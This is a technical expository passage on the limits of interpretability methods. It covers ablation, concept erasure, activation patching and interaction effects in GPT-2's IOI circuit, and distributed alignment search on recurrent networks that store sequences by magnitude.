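Gurnee and colleagues used ablation to check that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the curved code for character count described above. They took the k directions along which the average activations for the different counts varied most, and zeroed the activation's component in that subspace at a single early layer. As a control, they did the same with a random subspace of the same dimension. They measured the effect on the model's loss, which is higher when it predicts the next token less well, separately for tokens followed by a line break and for all others. Ablating the character-count subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

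The comparison between token types is stronger evidence than the random control. A random subspace of a large space usually contains little of an activation, so zeroing it probably changes the activation much less than zeroing the directions in which the averages vary most. The random control therefore doesn't rule out that the size of the change alone caused the effect. But a large change with no particular content should harm other predictions too, and the ablation didn't harm them much.

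The experiment supports the claim that the subspace matters for predicting line breaks. It can't show that the subspace contains only the character count, because zeroing also removes any other variable stored in the same directions. Gurnee and colleagues considered the ablation more justified here because the character count is active on most tokens, which makes it less likely to share the subspace with other variables. The small average effect on other tokens also suggests this, but the average could be small even if zeroing seriously damaged a variable that matters only rarely.

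### Ablating part of a neuron's range

If a neuron's meaning depends on the size of its activation, a researcher could try to ablate only some of its values. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* with neurons in BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They recorded each neuron's activations on texts from different classes, such as business, sports, and science and technology news. The activations for each class roughly followed a bell curve, and in the most salient neurons the curves had different centres and overlapped little. They then intervened on a neuron only when its activation was within a set number of standard deviations of the target class's mean. Compared with masking the whole neuron, this reduced the damage to other classes by up to 25 percentage points, or up to 14 on Llama.

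This is good evidence that masking a whole neuron removes more than the concept the researcher chose it for. It is weaker evidence for a magnitude code, in which one number holds two variables at once. Classes such as business and sports are alternative labels for one text, so a neuron with a different range for each may hold a single variable, the topic. Ranges would also be less useful in the toy code, where B alternates as x rises, so neither of its values has a single range.

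Overlap between the ranges limits the method further. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) examined ordinary neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few active features. In both, some units had clearly separated ranges for different concepts and others had considerable overlap. The paper therefore proposed suppressing a value strongly if only one concept produces it and weakly if several do. Where the ranges coincide completely, the researcher can't tell from that unit's value which concept to remove.

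### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A component found by studying one task may serve many others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI) and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They scored every attention head and MLP block with two fast approximations of activation patching, EAP-IG and RelP. They kept the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples and defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. They then zeroed each task's circuit and measured accuracy on every task. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons.

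Li and Subramani define the specificity gap as the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses when they ablate each of the other five. They measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of units in both by the number in at least one of them.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
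| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Typical share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers (EAP-IG, RelP) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Overlap between circuits of different tasks | 0.56 on average (EAP-IG) | at most 0.19, except between the two sets of science questions |

When whole components were ablated, removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Mean ablation gave similar results. The gap between the damage from ablating a task's own circuit and another task's was 1.6 and 6.9 points for components, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. The arbitrary choice of zero as the replacement value therefore doesn't explain why components and neurons differ.

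Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into shared components and components specific to one task, this time using only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

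Some of the overlap arises because the units are large. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 24. Its EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of those, so any two circuits had to be nearly the same. Zeroing almost every MLP block would presumably damage performance on any task.

The low specificity of components is therefore weak evidence that variables share a subspace. Each of those MLP blocks contains 9,216 neurons, and the neuron results suggest that two tasks often depend on the same block while using different neurons within it. But these results don't show that the variables occupy separate subspaces, because different neurons can write to overlapping directions in the residual stream. Li and Subramani mention superposition as one possible reason for the overlap. Another is that MLP blocks do processing that every task needs,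 such as converting tokens into a useful form.

Neuron circuits had the opposite weakness. Very few neurons recurred across examples of the same task, so ablating the recurring ones can miss the mechanism. Ablating the IOI neuron circuit, for instance, left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani also tested sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the features common to IOI examples again had no effect on accuracy, but ablating each example's top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. They concluded that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

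### Removing a concept and losing others with it

Some methods try to remove a variable, or concept, from the activations and leave everything else intact. A common one, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear probe to predict the concept, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats until a linear probe can no longer predict the concept. Amnesic probing uses INLP to remove a concept, then measures performance on the main task. If performance drops, the researcher concludes that the network was using the concept.

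*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that this conclusion can be false even when the concept has its own dimensions. Suppose an activation has one coordinate, m, for a person's profession and another, g, for their gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of m alone. The ideal gender probe would use only g. But if profession and gender are correlated in the training data, a probe that also uses m may separate the genders by a wider margin, so training can favour it even when g alone gives perfect accuracy.

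Say the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Removing it changes the profession coordinate to

m′ = m − 0.6(0.6m + 0.8g) = 0.64m − 0.48g

Two people both have m = 1, but one has g = 2 and the other has g = −2. After the removal, m′ is −0.32 for the first and 1.60 for the second, so the classifier, which had assigned them the same profession, now assigns them different ones. The operation was meant to remove gender, but it made the classifier depend on gender, which it had previously ignored. Removing a second direction would leave nothing in this two-dimensional space.

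To test the method on networks that they knew didn't use the concept, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples in which the concept had only one value. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". INLP should not have affected its accuracy, but accuracy fell to the level of random guessing whenever the concept was correlated with the task. On two tasks with tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded in each case that the classifier used the concept.

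Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues stopped it when accuracy began to drop on a synthetic task where the concept and task labels agreed in 80% of examples. Changing the concept in the input then moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

These errors resemble the effects of a shared subspace but have a different cause. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, a clean direction for the concept exists but the probe fails to find it, so a better removal method could help. Later methods have reduced the collateral damage. *LEACE* (2023) notes that INLP often has to delete several dozen dimensions, and derives a linear eraser that changes the activations as little as possible. Using this eraser to remove part of speech at every layer of seven language models still raised their prediction loss from 0.62–0.90 to 1.73–3.57,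 while random erasure had little effect. Part of speech is correlated with much else in a sentence, so the increase doesn't show how much the models rely on part of speech itself.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents a method that prevents linear prediction of a concept but keeps the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. When task and concept were highly correlated, it tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier methods, which suggests that some of the damage those methods caused was avoidable.

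Neither method can separate the variables in the toy codes. In the magnitude code, x covaries with both A and B, and the only way to prevent linear prediction of B is to replace x with a constant, which removes A as well. The covariance with A can't be preserved, because both covariances lie along the same dimension. In the sign code, neither coordinate covaries with B, so a linear eraser for B leaves the activation unchanged. The network can still compute B by multiplying x and y, but a researcher who saw no change in its behaviour would conclude that it doesn't use B.

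## Why patching a whole component can give it too much or too little credit

Activation patching avoids one problem with ablation because it substitutes an activation the network produced on a real input. But patching a component replaces every variable it encodes, while the rest of the network keeps its values from the base input. If the network reads a variable by combining the component with something else, the patched run combines parts of two different inputs and can produce the wrong value.

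### Patching one coordinate of the sign code

In the sign code, x = AB and y = A, so B = xy. Suppose a network outputs xy, and a researcher can patch x and y separately. Copying x from a source input (s) into a base run (b) gives the output

x_s · y_b = A_s · B_s · A_b

This equals the source's B if the two inputs have the same A, and the opposite of the source's B if they don't.

| Patched | Source input | Output equals the source's B | Output equals the base's B |
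|---|---|---|---|
| x | any of the four | half the time | half the time |
| x | same A as the base | always | half the time |
| x | opposite A | never | half the time |
| y | any of the four | half the time | half the time |
| x and y | any of the four | always | half the time |

Patching x can mislead a researcher about B, because x determines B only in combination with A. When sources are drawn from all four inputs, patching x transfers B correctly half the time. This is no better than not patching, since the base and source have the same B half the time, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that x has nothing to do with B. When the base and source have the same A, the transfer always works, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that x encodes B on its own.

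Patching y is also misleading because y carries no information about B, yet copying it from an input with the opposite A flips the output every time.

### Noising, denoising and the interaction

The measured effect also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose the clean input is (A, B) = (+1, +1) and the corrupted input is (−1, +1). B is the same in both, so the network outputs +1 each time and the total effect of changing the input is 0. Noising x puts its corrupted value, −1, into the clean run and lowers the output from +1 to −1, an effect of +2. Denoising x puts its clean value, +1, into the corrupted run. This also lowers the output from +1 to −1, but the effect is −2 because denoising measures how much the clean value raises the output.

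Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general account of such disagreements, using terms from causal mediation analysis. Let Y(r, m) be the output when the rest of the network runs on input r, the component has its activation from input m, and later layers recompute as usual. For a clean input c and a corrupted input c′, the noising effect is the natural indirect effect (NIE), the denoising effect is the pure indirect effect (PIE), and the difference between them is the interaction effect (INT):

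NIE = Y(c, c) − Y(c, c′)

PIE = Y(c′, c) − Y(c′, c′)

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(c, c) − Y(c, c′) − Y(c′, c) + Y(c′, c′)

In the example, the interaction is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so NIE = PIE + INT becomes 2 = −2 + 4.

The interaction is between the component and its bypass, which is every path that carries information about the input to later layers without going through the component. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream runs past it. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer. The pure direct effect (PDE) is the effect of changing the bypass alone while the component stays corrupted, Y(c, c′) − Y(c′, c′). The total effect is PIE + PDE + INT, which is −2 − 2 + 4 = 0 in the example.

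The simplest cases are the AND and OR circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda used to show that noising and denoising can disagree. If both parts change from 1 to 0, one part of the AND circuit has a noising effect of 1, a denoising effect of 0 and an interaction of +1, while one part of the OR circuit has a noising effect of 0, a denoising effect of 1 and an interaction of −1. The sign code is a worse case than either circuit because its noising and denoising effects have opposite signs.

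The result also depends on the corrupted input. With (+1, +1) as the clean input, the other three inputs give these effects for x:

| Corrupted (A, B) | Total effect | Noising x | Denoising x | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, +1) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, A and B both change, so x = AB stays the same. The network's output changes because B changes, but patching x has no effect, and patching y accounts for the entire change. Noising and denoising give the same result, which attributes the change to y even though y encodes only A.

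Averaging over all four possible corrupted inputs, including the clean input itself, doesn't help, because the average noising effect is 1 for both x and y, while the average denoising effect is 0 for both. A researcher could report that both coordinates matter or that neither does, depending on whether they used noising or denoising.

### The interaction as curvature

An interaction requires the later computation to be nonlinear in a particular way. Let Ψ be the function from the residual stream to the output, δ_M the change in the component between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in the bypass. The four runs in the formula correspond to the corners of a parallelogram in activation space, with sides δ_M and δ_B. If Ψ is smooth, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

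INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. The proof is short. NIE and PIE are each the change in the output as the component moves from its corrupted to its clean value, first with the bypass clean and then with it corrupted. Subtracting one from the other measures how the slope along δ_M changes along δ_B, which is a second derivative.

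For the sign code, Ψ = xy, so its mixed second derivative with respect to x and y is 1. Between (+1, +1) and (−1, +1), x and y each change by 2, so the interaction is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, as before.

The formula also implies that the interaction can't exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in the parallelogram. The interaction is zero if either the component or the bypass doesn't change, which explains the two zeros in the table above. In the first row y stays the same, and in the last row x does. The interaction is also zero if the effects of moving the component and the bypass simply add up.

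Similar prompts should therefore produce small interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this in three small language models by ranking attention heads by their average noising effect and again by their average denoising effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes from singular to plural | 0.989 |
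| Indirect object identification (IOI) | the two names swap | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | a different profession | 0.826 |
| Greater-Than (completing a span of years) | the start year ends in 01 | 0.517 |
| IOI | three unrelated names replace the original ones | 0.509 |

The comparison across tasks is only suggestive because the tasks differ in more than how similar their prompts are. The two IOI rows are better evidence because they concern the same task. But using similar prompts can make noising and denoising agree by testing less of the mechanism. For example, swapping the names leaves one name repeated, so the experiment can't reveal heads that only detect the repetition.

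### Networks with a separate subspace for each variable

Tracr compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer and gives each variable its own orthogonal subspace. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found only very small interactions in the transformers it produces. In such a network, a component writes only to the directions of its own variable, and the bypass carries the other variables in different directions. If later layers process the two separately and add the results, the component's effect doesn't depend on what the bypass carries.

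Separate subspaces make this possible but don't guarantee it. Suppose p and q are each 0 or 1, are represented along perpendicular directions, and feed into a neuron that computes ReLU(p + q − 1). The neuron outputs 1 only when both are 1, so the interaction between p and q is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

Researchers use compiled transformers as benchmarks because they know the correct circuit in advance. These networks mostly lack the interactions that affect trained ones, so a method's success on them is weak evidence that its scores are reliable for a language model.

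### How noising and denoising rank the heads of the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit is a useful example from a trained model because Wang and colleagues had described its heads in detail before anyone measured these interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small using 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair consists of an IOI sentence and the same sentence with three unrelated names. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero, and effects are in units of logit difference.

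| Head | Group | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H0 | Name Mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
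| L4H11 | Previous Token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Noising understates the contribution of the Name Movers. L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head, but the interaction cancels almost all of it. Noising L9H6 raises the logit difference, which makes the head look harmful. Heimersheim and Nanda expected backup heads to hide only part of the original component's effect, since earlier work had found that they restore about 70% of what it contributed. For L9H6, the other heads more than make up for the loss.

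*Copy Suppression* (2023) identifies two parts of this response. When the Name Movers stop copying "Mary", backup heads copy it more, and the Negative Name Movers suppress it less. Denoising avoids both effects because the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Nothing else in that run supports "Mary", so the restored Name Mover makes its full contribution.

Denoising undervalues the nine heads that detect the repeated name (the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads). Noising ranks all nine among the top 26 heads, the "top 26" cutoff being the size of the circuit, but denoising puts only L5H5 in its top 26. Restoring one of these heads in the corrupted run can still make later heads ignore a position, but the Name Movers have only unrelated names to copy, so the difference between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" barely changes.

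Denoising a late head also gives it credit for what earlier components did. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation from the clean run reflects clean versions of everything before it. L9H9 attends to "Mary" in the clean run because the S-Inhibition heads direct its attention there, so patching in its clean activation also brings in their effect.

These are averages, and the denoising effect varies widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the effect is larger than its average.

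### Why the effects of single heads don't add up

When a researcher ablates several components at once, the total loss is the sum of their individual losses plus an interaction term for every group of two or more. Twenty-six heads form about 67 million such groups, which is too many to measure.

In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each MLP partly compensates when the other is removed, so testing them one at a time understates how much they matter together. For most other pairs among the first four MLPs, ablating both had less effect than the sum of the separate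 ablations, as one would expect of a chain, since removing an early step reduces what the later steps can contribute.

In the IOI circuit, the individual noising effects of the 26 heads add up to 5.66, well above the normal logit difference of about 3.6. One reason is that the sum counts some losses twice. The S-Inhibition heads pass on what the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads detect, so ablating a head from either group removes some of the same signal.

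Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and one of these earlier heads. For every pair, the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the two separate losses. The largest overlap was between L8H6 and L5H5. Their separate effects sum to about 2.30, but the cross-interaction of −0.503 lowers the joint loss to about 1.79. Adding single-head effects therefore overstates what these heads contribute together.

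A researcher can't tell the cause of an interaction from its sign. Ablating a Negative Name Mover increases the effect of each of the four S-Inhibition heads. The effect of L8H6, for instance, rises from 1.21 to about 1.84 without L10H7. In the two MLPs, the same sign came from overlapping functions, but S-Inhibition heads and Negative Name Movers have different functions. Without the S-Inhibition heads, the Name Movers probably copy "John" more often, and the Negative Name Movers limit the damage by suppressing it.

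### Which backup heads take over

Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Movers and classified as backups the eight heads that then had the largest direct effect on the output. They suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, caused the redundancy.

As a group, the backup heads do compensate. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three Name Movers and found that the eight backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they kept the backups from responding by holding them at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57.

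Measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues show which of the eight heads respond. The last column is the sum of each head's normal noising effect and its cross-interaction with the three Name Movers, which gives the head's effect once the Name Movers are gone.

| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact model | Effect with Name Movers | Effect without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | attends to the first "John" and writes "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 |
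| L10H2 | attends to both names and copies both | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| L10H6 | resembles a Name Mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| L11H9 | attends to both names and copies both | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| L9H7 | attends to the second "John" and writes against it | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| L10H1 | resembles a Name Mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| L9H0 | resembles a Name Mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| L10H10 | resembles a Name Mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |

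The eight effects add up to 0.45 with the Name Movers and 1.51 without them. These figures are close to those from Gong and colleagues, even though the two teams measured different things. But L11H2 and L10H2 account for about four fifths of the increase, and L11H2, which normally favours the wrong name, responds most. Three of the four heads that behave like Name Movers look like spares but don't take over when the Name Movers are gone, since their effects change by less than 0.02.

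The interaction effect (INT) doesn't identify the backup heads. L10H10 has an interaction of −0.368, and negative is the expected sign for a backup, but it barely responds when the Name Movers are removed. L11H2 responds strongly, though its interaction is only 0.002. INT compares a head's effect when everything around it is clean with its effect when everything around it is corrupted, so it can't isolate the influence of the Name Movers. To find out whether component A backs up component B, a researcher has to remove B and measure A again.

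Gong and colleagues turned this into a search method. They prove that scores from the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from a component that does nothing, so they rank heads by how much their effect grows after the Name Movers are removed. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the signal depends on which heads are missing. The 94% is somewhat surprising given how little several of these backups responded in the table. The difference may be partly because this method measures changes across all the model's predictions, while the table covers only the two names.

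Another approach is to prevent the compensation. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patch a group of heads while holding some later heads at their clean values, and average over different choices of which to hold. Ordinary noising gave the backups an effect of 0.74 and the Name Movers 0.14. With later heads held fixed, the effects were 0.60 and 1.16. Ranking the Name Movers above the backups fits the accepted account of the circuit better, but these effects are measured in a network that can't respond as it normally would. The method also didn't reliably improve the search for circuits. Holding all eligible later heads fixed lowered all three quality scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and two of the three on Qwen3-1.7B.

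### Why an interaction is not evidence of a shared subspace

An interaction shows that the effects of a component and its surroundings are not separable, but this can happen even when no two variables share a subspace. Suppose a second network stores two unrelated variables, P and Q, on separate axes and outputs their product. Its activations and outputs match those of the sign-code network exactly, with P in place of x and Q in place of y, so every patch gives the same result, including the interaction of 4. The networks differ only in what their coordinates encode, which doesn't affect the interaction.

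Finding no interaction is no more informative than finding one. In linear superposition, patching along one variable's direction can also change the value read out for another. If the rest of the computation is linear, the effects still add, so the interaction is zero. The interaction is also zero for two of the three corrupted inputs above in the sign code, even though x always depends on both variables.

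In the IOI circuit, many interactions are between separate heads, and they can arise from how a later head responds to an earlier one. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, found that when they fixed a Name Mover's output directly, changing an S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by a median of only 2.62%. The two outputs combine almost additively, so the strong dependence between these groups probably comes mainly from the S-Inhibition heads changing where the Name Movers attend, as described in the original account of the circuit.

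Even so, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions rather than try to remove them. Ranking by denoising alone removes interactions from the score but loses nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name. Controlling for interactions completely would require a search over combinations of components, which is impossible for a large model. In epidemiology, researchers study interactions for their own sake, because the same cause may harm one group and help another. For a language model, a large interaction is a sign that a component's measured effect may not hold on other prompts, or that a ranking based on one component at a time may miss part of the mechanism.

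This is a good argument for measuring interactions alongside ordinary patching effects, especially since patching in both directions already produces the four outputs in the formula. Interactions are less convincing as a way to work out what each component does. The patterns in the IOI circuit are readable largely because earlier work had already sorted its heads into groups with distinct roles, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues caution that researchers can't assume such clean groups elsewhere. Even with those labels, the interaction effect pointed to the wrong backup heads.

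## Variables stored at different magnitudes in the same directions

Patching a whole component replaces every variable in it, so researchers often search for a smaller subspace that holds only the variable of interest. Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates this search. But if the variables share all their directions, no such subspace exists, and the search fails even though the network stores and uses the variables. The best example from trained networks is the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, mentioned earlier as a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

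A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a single vector, its hidden state, after each symbol. Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences of one to nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30. Each network read the symbols, followed by a marker, and then had to output them in order. While repeating, it received its own previous output as input. They trained on a million sequences and tested on 5,000 others, with five runs at each of six hidden-state sizes from 48 to 1,024. The smallest networks repeated 95% of the sequences without error, and those of size 128 or more repeated practically all of them.

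After the marker, the hidden state is the network's only record of the sequence. A network that repeats nine symbols correctly must therefore have stored all nine in that state, in some form.

### How closing gates give each position its own scale

The networks were built from gated recurrent units (GRUs). When symbol t arrives, a GRU computes a candidate vector uₜ from the symbol and the old state, and a gate zₜ with values between 0 and 1. The new state is a mixture of the old state and the candidate:

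hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two vectors. The candidate replaces the old entry where the gate is 1, and the old entry stays where the gate is 0.

Each update shrinks the contributions of earlier symbols. Suppose the gate is 0.5 for the first of three symbols, 0.2 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The final state then contains the first candidate with a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, the second with 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the third with 0.10. Each position has its own scale, and the symbol that the network must output first has the largest. If the gate had stayed at 0.5, the weights would have been 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, so the last symbol would have had the largest weight instead.

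In a network of size 64, Csordás and colleagues found that all the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on. In a network of size 1,024, the gates closed sharply and at different times. This froze some entries of the state after each position, so different positions ended up in different entries.

To read a state with graded scales, the network outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives it back as input and subtracts it from the state. The next symbol then has the largest scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network must peel off one layer to reach the next. The magnitude code x = 3A + B is a version of this with two positions and two symbols. Its decoder reads A first and subtracts 3A before it reads B.

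They also built a toy network in which each scale is 0.4 times the one before, and all five training runs reached perfect accuracy. With any ratio below 0.5, each symbol outweighs all later ones together. At 0.4, the later scales add up to at most 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … ≈ 0.67 times the symbol's own scale. But the ninth symbol then has a scale of only 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.0007, while adjacent numbers near 1 in the 16-bit format that the researchers also tried are at least 0.0039 apart, so a single entry of the state couldn't hold nine symbols this way. The trained networks still worked with 16-bit numbers, possibly because they spread the code over many entries.

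### Three hypotheses about the stored sequence

Csordás and colleagues first hypothesized that each position has its own linear subspace. They tested this with a form of DAS that learns a rotation of the hidden state and assigns each rotated dimension to at most one position. They chose a target sequence such as "f d a c" and selected each position with probability one half. If they selected the first and third, the base might be "k d m c" and the source "f p a r". Copying the values in those two positions' subspaces from source to base should make the network output "f d a c".

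The second hypothesis was that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring symbols. Pairs suit a network that receives its own output, because it can find the pair that starts with the current symbol and output its second symbol. This lookup fails when a symbol occurs twice, so the network would need another mechanism. Changing one symbol means replacing both pairs that contain it.

The third hypothesis was the magnitude code. To replace the symbol at position j, the researchers added a scaled difference to the state:

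h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_new − e_old), where sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

Each symbol has one vector e, the same at every position, and sⱼ sets the scale for position j. Training fits the symbol vectors and the parameters g, γ, β and b while the network's own weights stay frozen.

| Hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly, no intervention | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
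| Swap a subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap a subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude-based edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

An intervention counts as successful only if the whole output sequence is right. The position test is the hardest of the three because it changes about half the positions at once, while the other two tests change one symbol at a time. Some of the gap between 0.18 and 0.97 at size 256 may come from this difference. But it can't explain the results at sizes 48 and 64, where swapping pairs almost never worked and the magnitude-based edit usually did.

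When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, the edit's accuracy fell to 21%. With β = 1, the scale still grows with position, by the same amount in every entry. The control therefore shows that the edit depends on a learned decay, but it doesn't test an edit that ignores position.

### Why the linear search missed the symbols

In an ideal magnitude code, the state is a sum of symbol vectors, each multiplied by the scale of its position. The value along any direction w is

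wᵀh = s₁wᵀe₁ + s₂wᵀe₂ + … + s_L wᵀe_L

where eⱼ is the vector of the symbol at position j. If w responds to a symbol at position 1, it also responds to that symbol at every other position, only more weakly. If w is perpendicular to all the symbol vectors, it responds to none of them. No direction belongs to a single position, so a search for one subspace per position must fail.

The hidden state must store the symbols by position, because it is the only route from the input to the output and the network repeats nearly every sequence. Someone with only the DAS score of 0.00 might conclude that it doesn't, and so miss this function.

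The code x = 3A + B has the same problem in one dimension. Suppose the base is (A, B) = (+1, +1), so x = 4, and the researcher wants to change B to −1 and keep A. A source with B = −1 has x = 2 if its A is +1 and x = −4 if its A is −1. Copying −4 changes both variables. Swapping the line gives the predicted result in eight of the sixteen base-source pairs, those in which both inputs have the same A. Leaving x alone also succeeds in eight, those with the same B. In one dimension, DAS can only swap the whole line or nothing, so training cannot raise its interchange intervention accuracy above 50%.

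Adding the difference between the new value B′ and the old value B works every time:

3A + B + (B′ − B) = 3A + B′

In the example, 4 + (−1 − 1) = 2, which the decoder decodes as A = +1 and B = −1. The researcher needs to know both values of B and the scale at which the network stores B, but not the value of A.

How much does a successful addition reveal about the code? The answer depends on which alternatives it excludes.

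| Code | Swapping a fixed subspace changes B alone | Adding a vector set by B and B′ changes B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Separate axes, (3A, B) | yes | yes |
| Magnitude code, 3A + B | no | yes |
| Sign code, (AB, A) | no | no |

The addition fails in the sign code because the displacement that changes B depends on A. When the addition succeeds, it therefore shows that the variables contribute to the state additively, but not whether they share directions. Only the swap distinguishes separate axes from the magnitude code, because it fails in the magnitude code. That failure is evidence of shared directions only if the search could have found separate axes had they existed.

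### Whether DAS could have found the subspaces

Csordás and colleagues tested this with networks that received only a blank symbol as input while repeating. Without their own output as feedback, these networks had no easy way to remove one symbol at a time.

| Intervention on networks without feedback | Size 48 | Size 64 | Size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a subspace per position | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
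| Swap a subspace per pair | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude-based edit | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.98 |

In size-64 networks without feedback, DAS found subspaces for pairs with 95% accuracy, compared with 1% in the networks with feedback. The method can therefore find subspaces in a state that small. The pair intervention's score of 0.18 at size 48 doesn't support the paper's claim that it succeeds at every size. The size-48 networks without feedback also hadn't learned the task well, so they make a poor control. The result at size 64 is therefore much more secure than the one at size 48, even though the contrast between scores is about as large.

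Probes of size-64 networks with feedback give further evidence. A linear probe recovered the sequence 1% of the time and an MLP probe 4%. A recurrent probe recovered it 98% of the time when it received its own previous outputs and 25% when it didn't. A probe built to subtract one scaled symbol after another reached 97%. A nonlinear probe had succeeded on stone colour in Othello-GPT, but nonlinear probes can also miss information if they have to read everything in a single pass, as the MLP probe did here.

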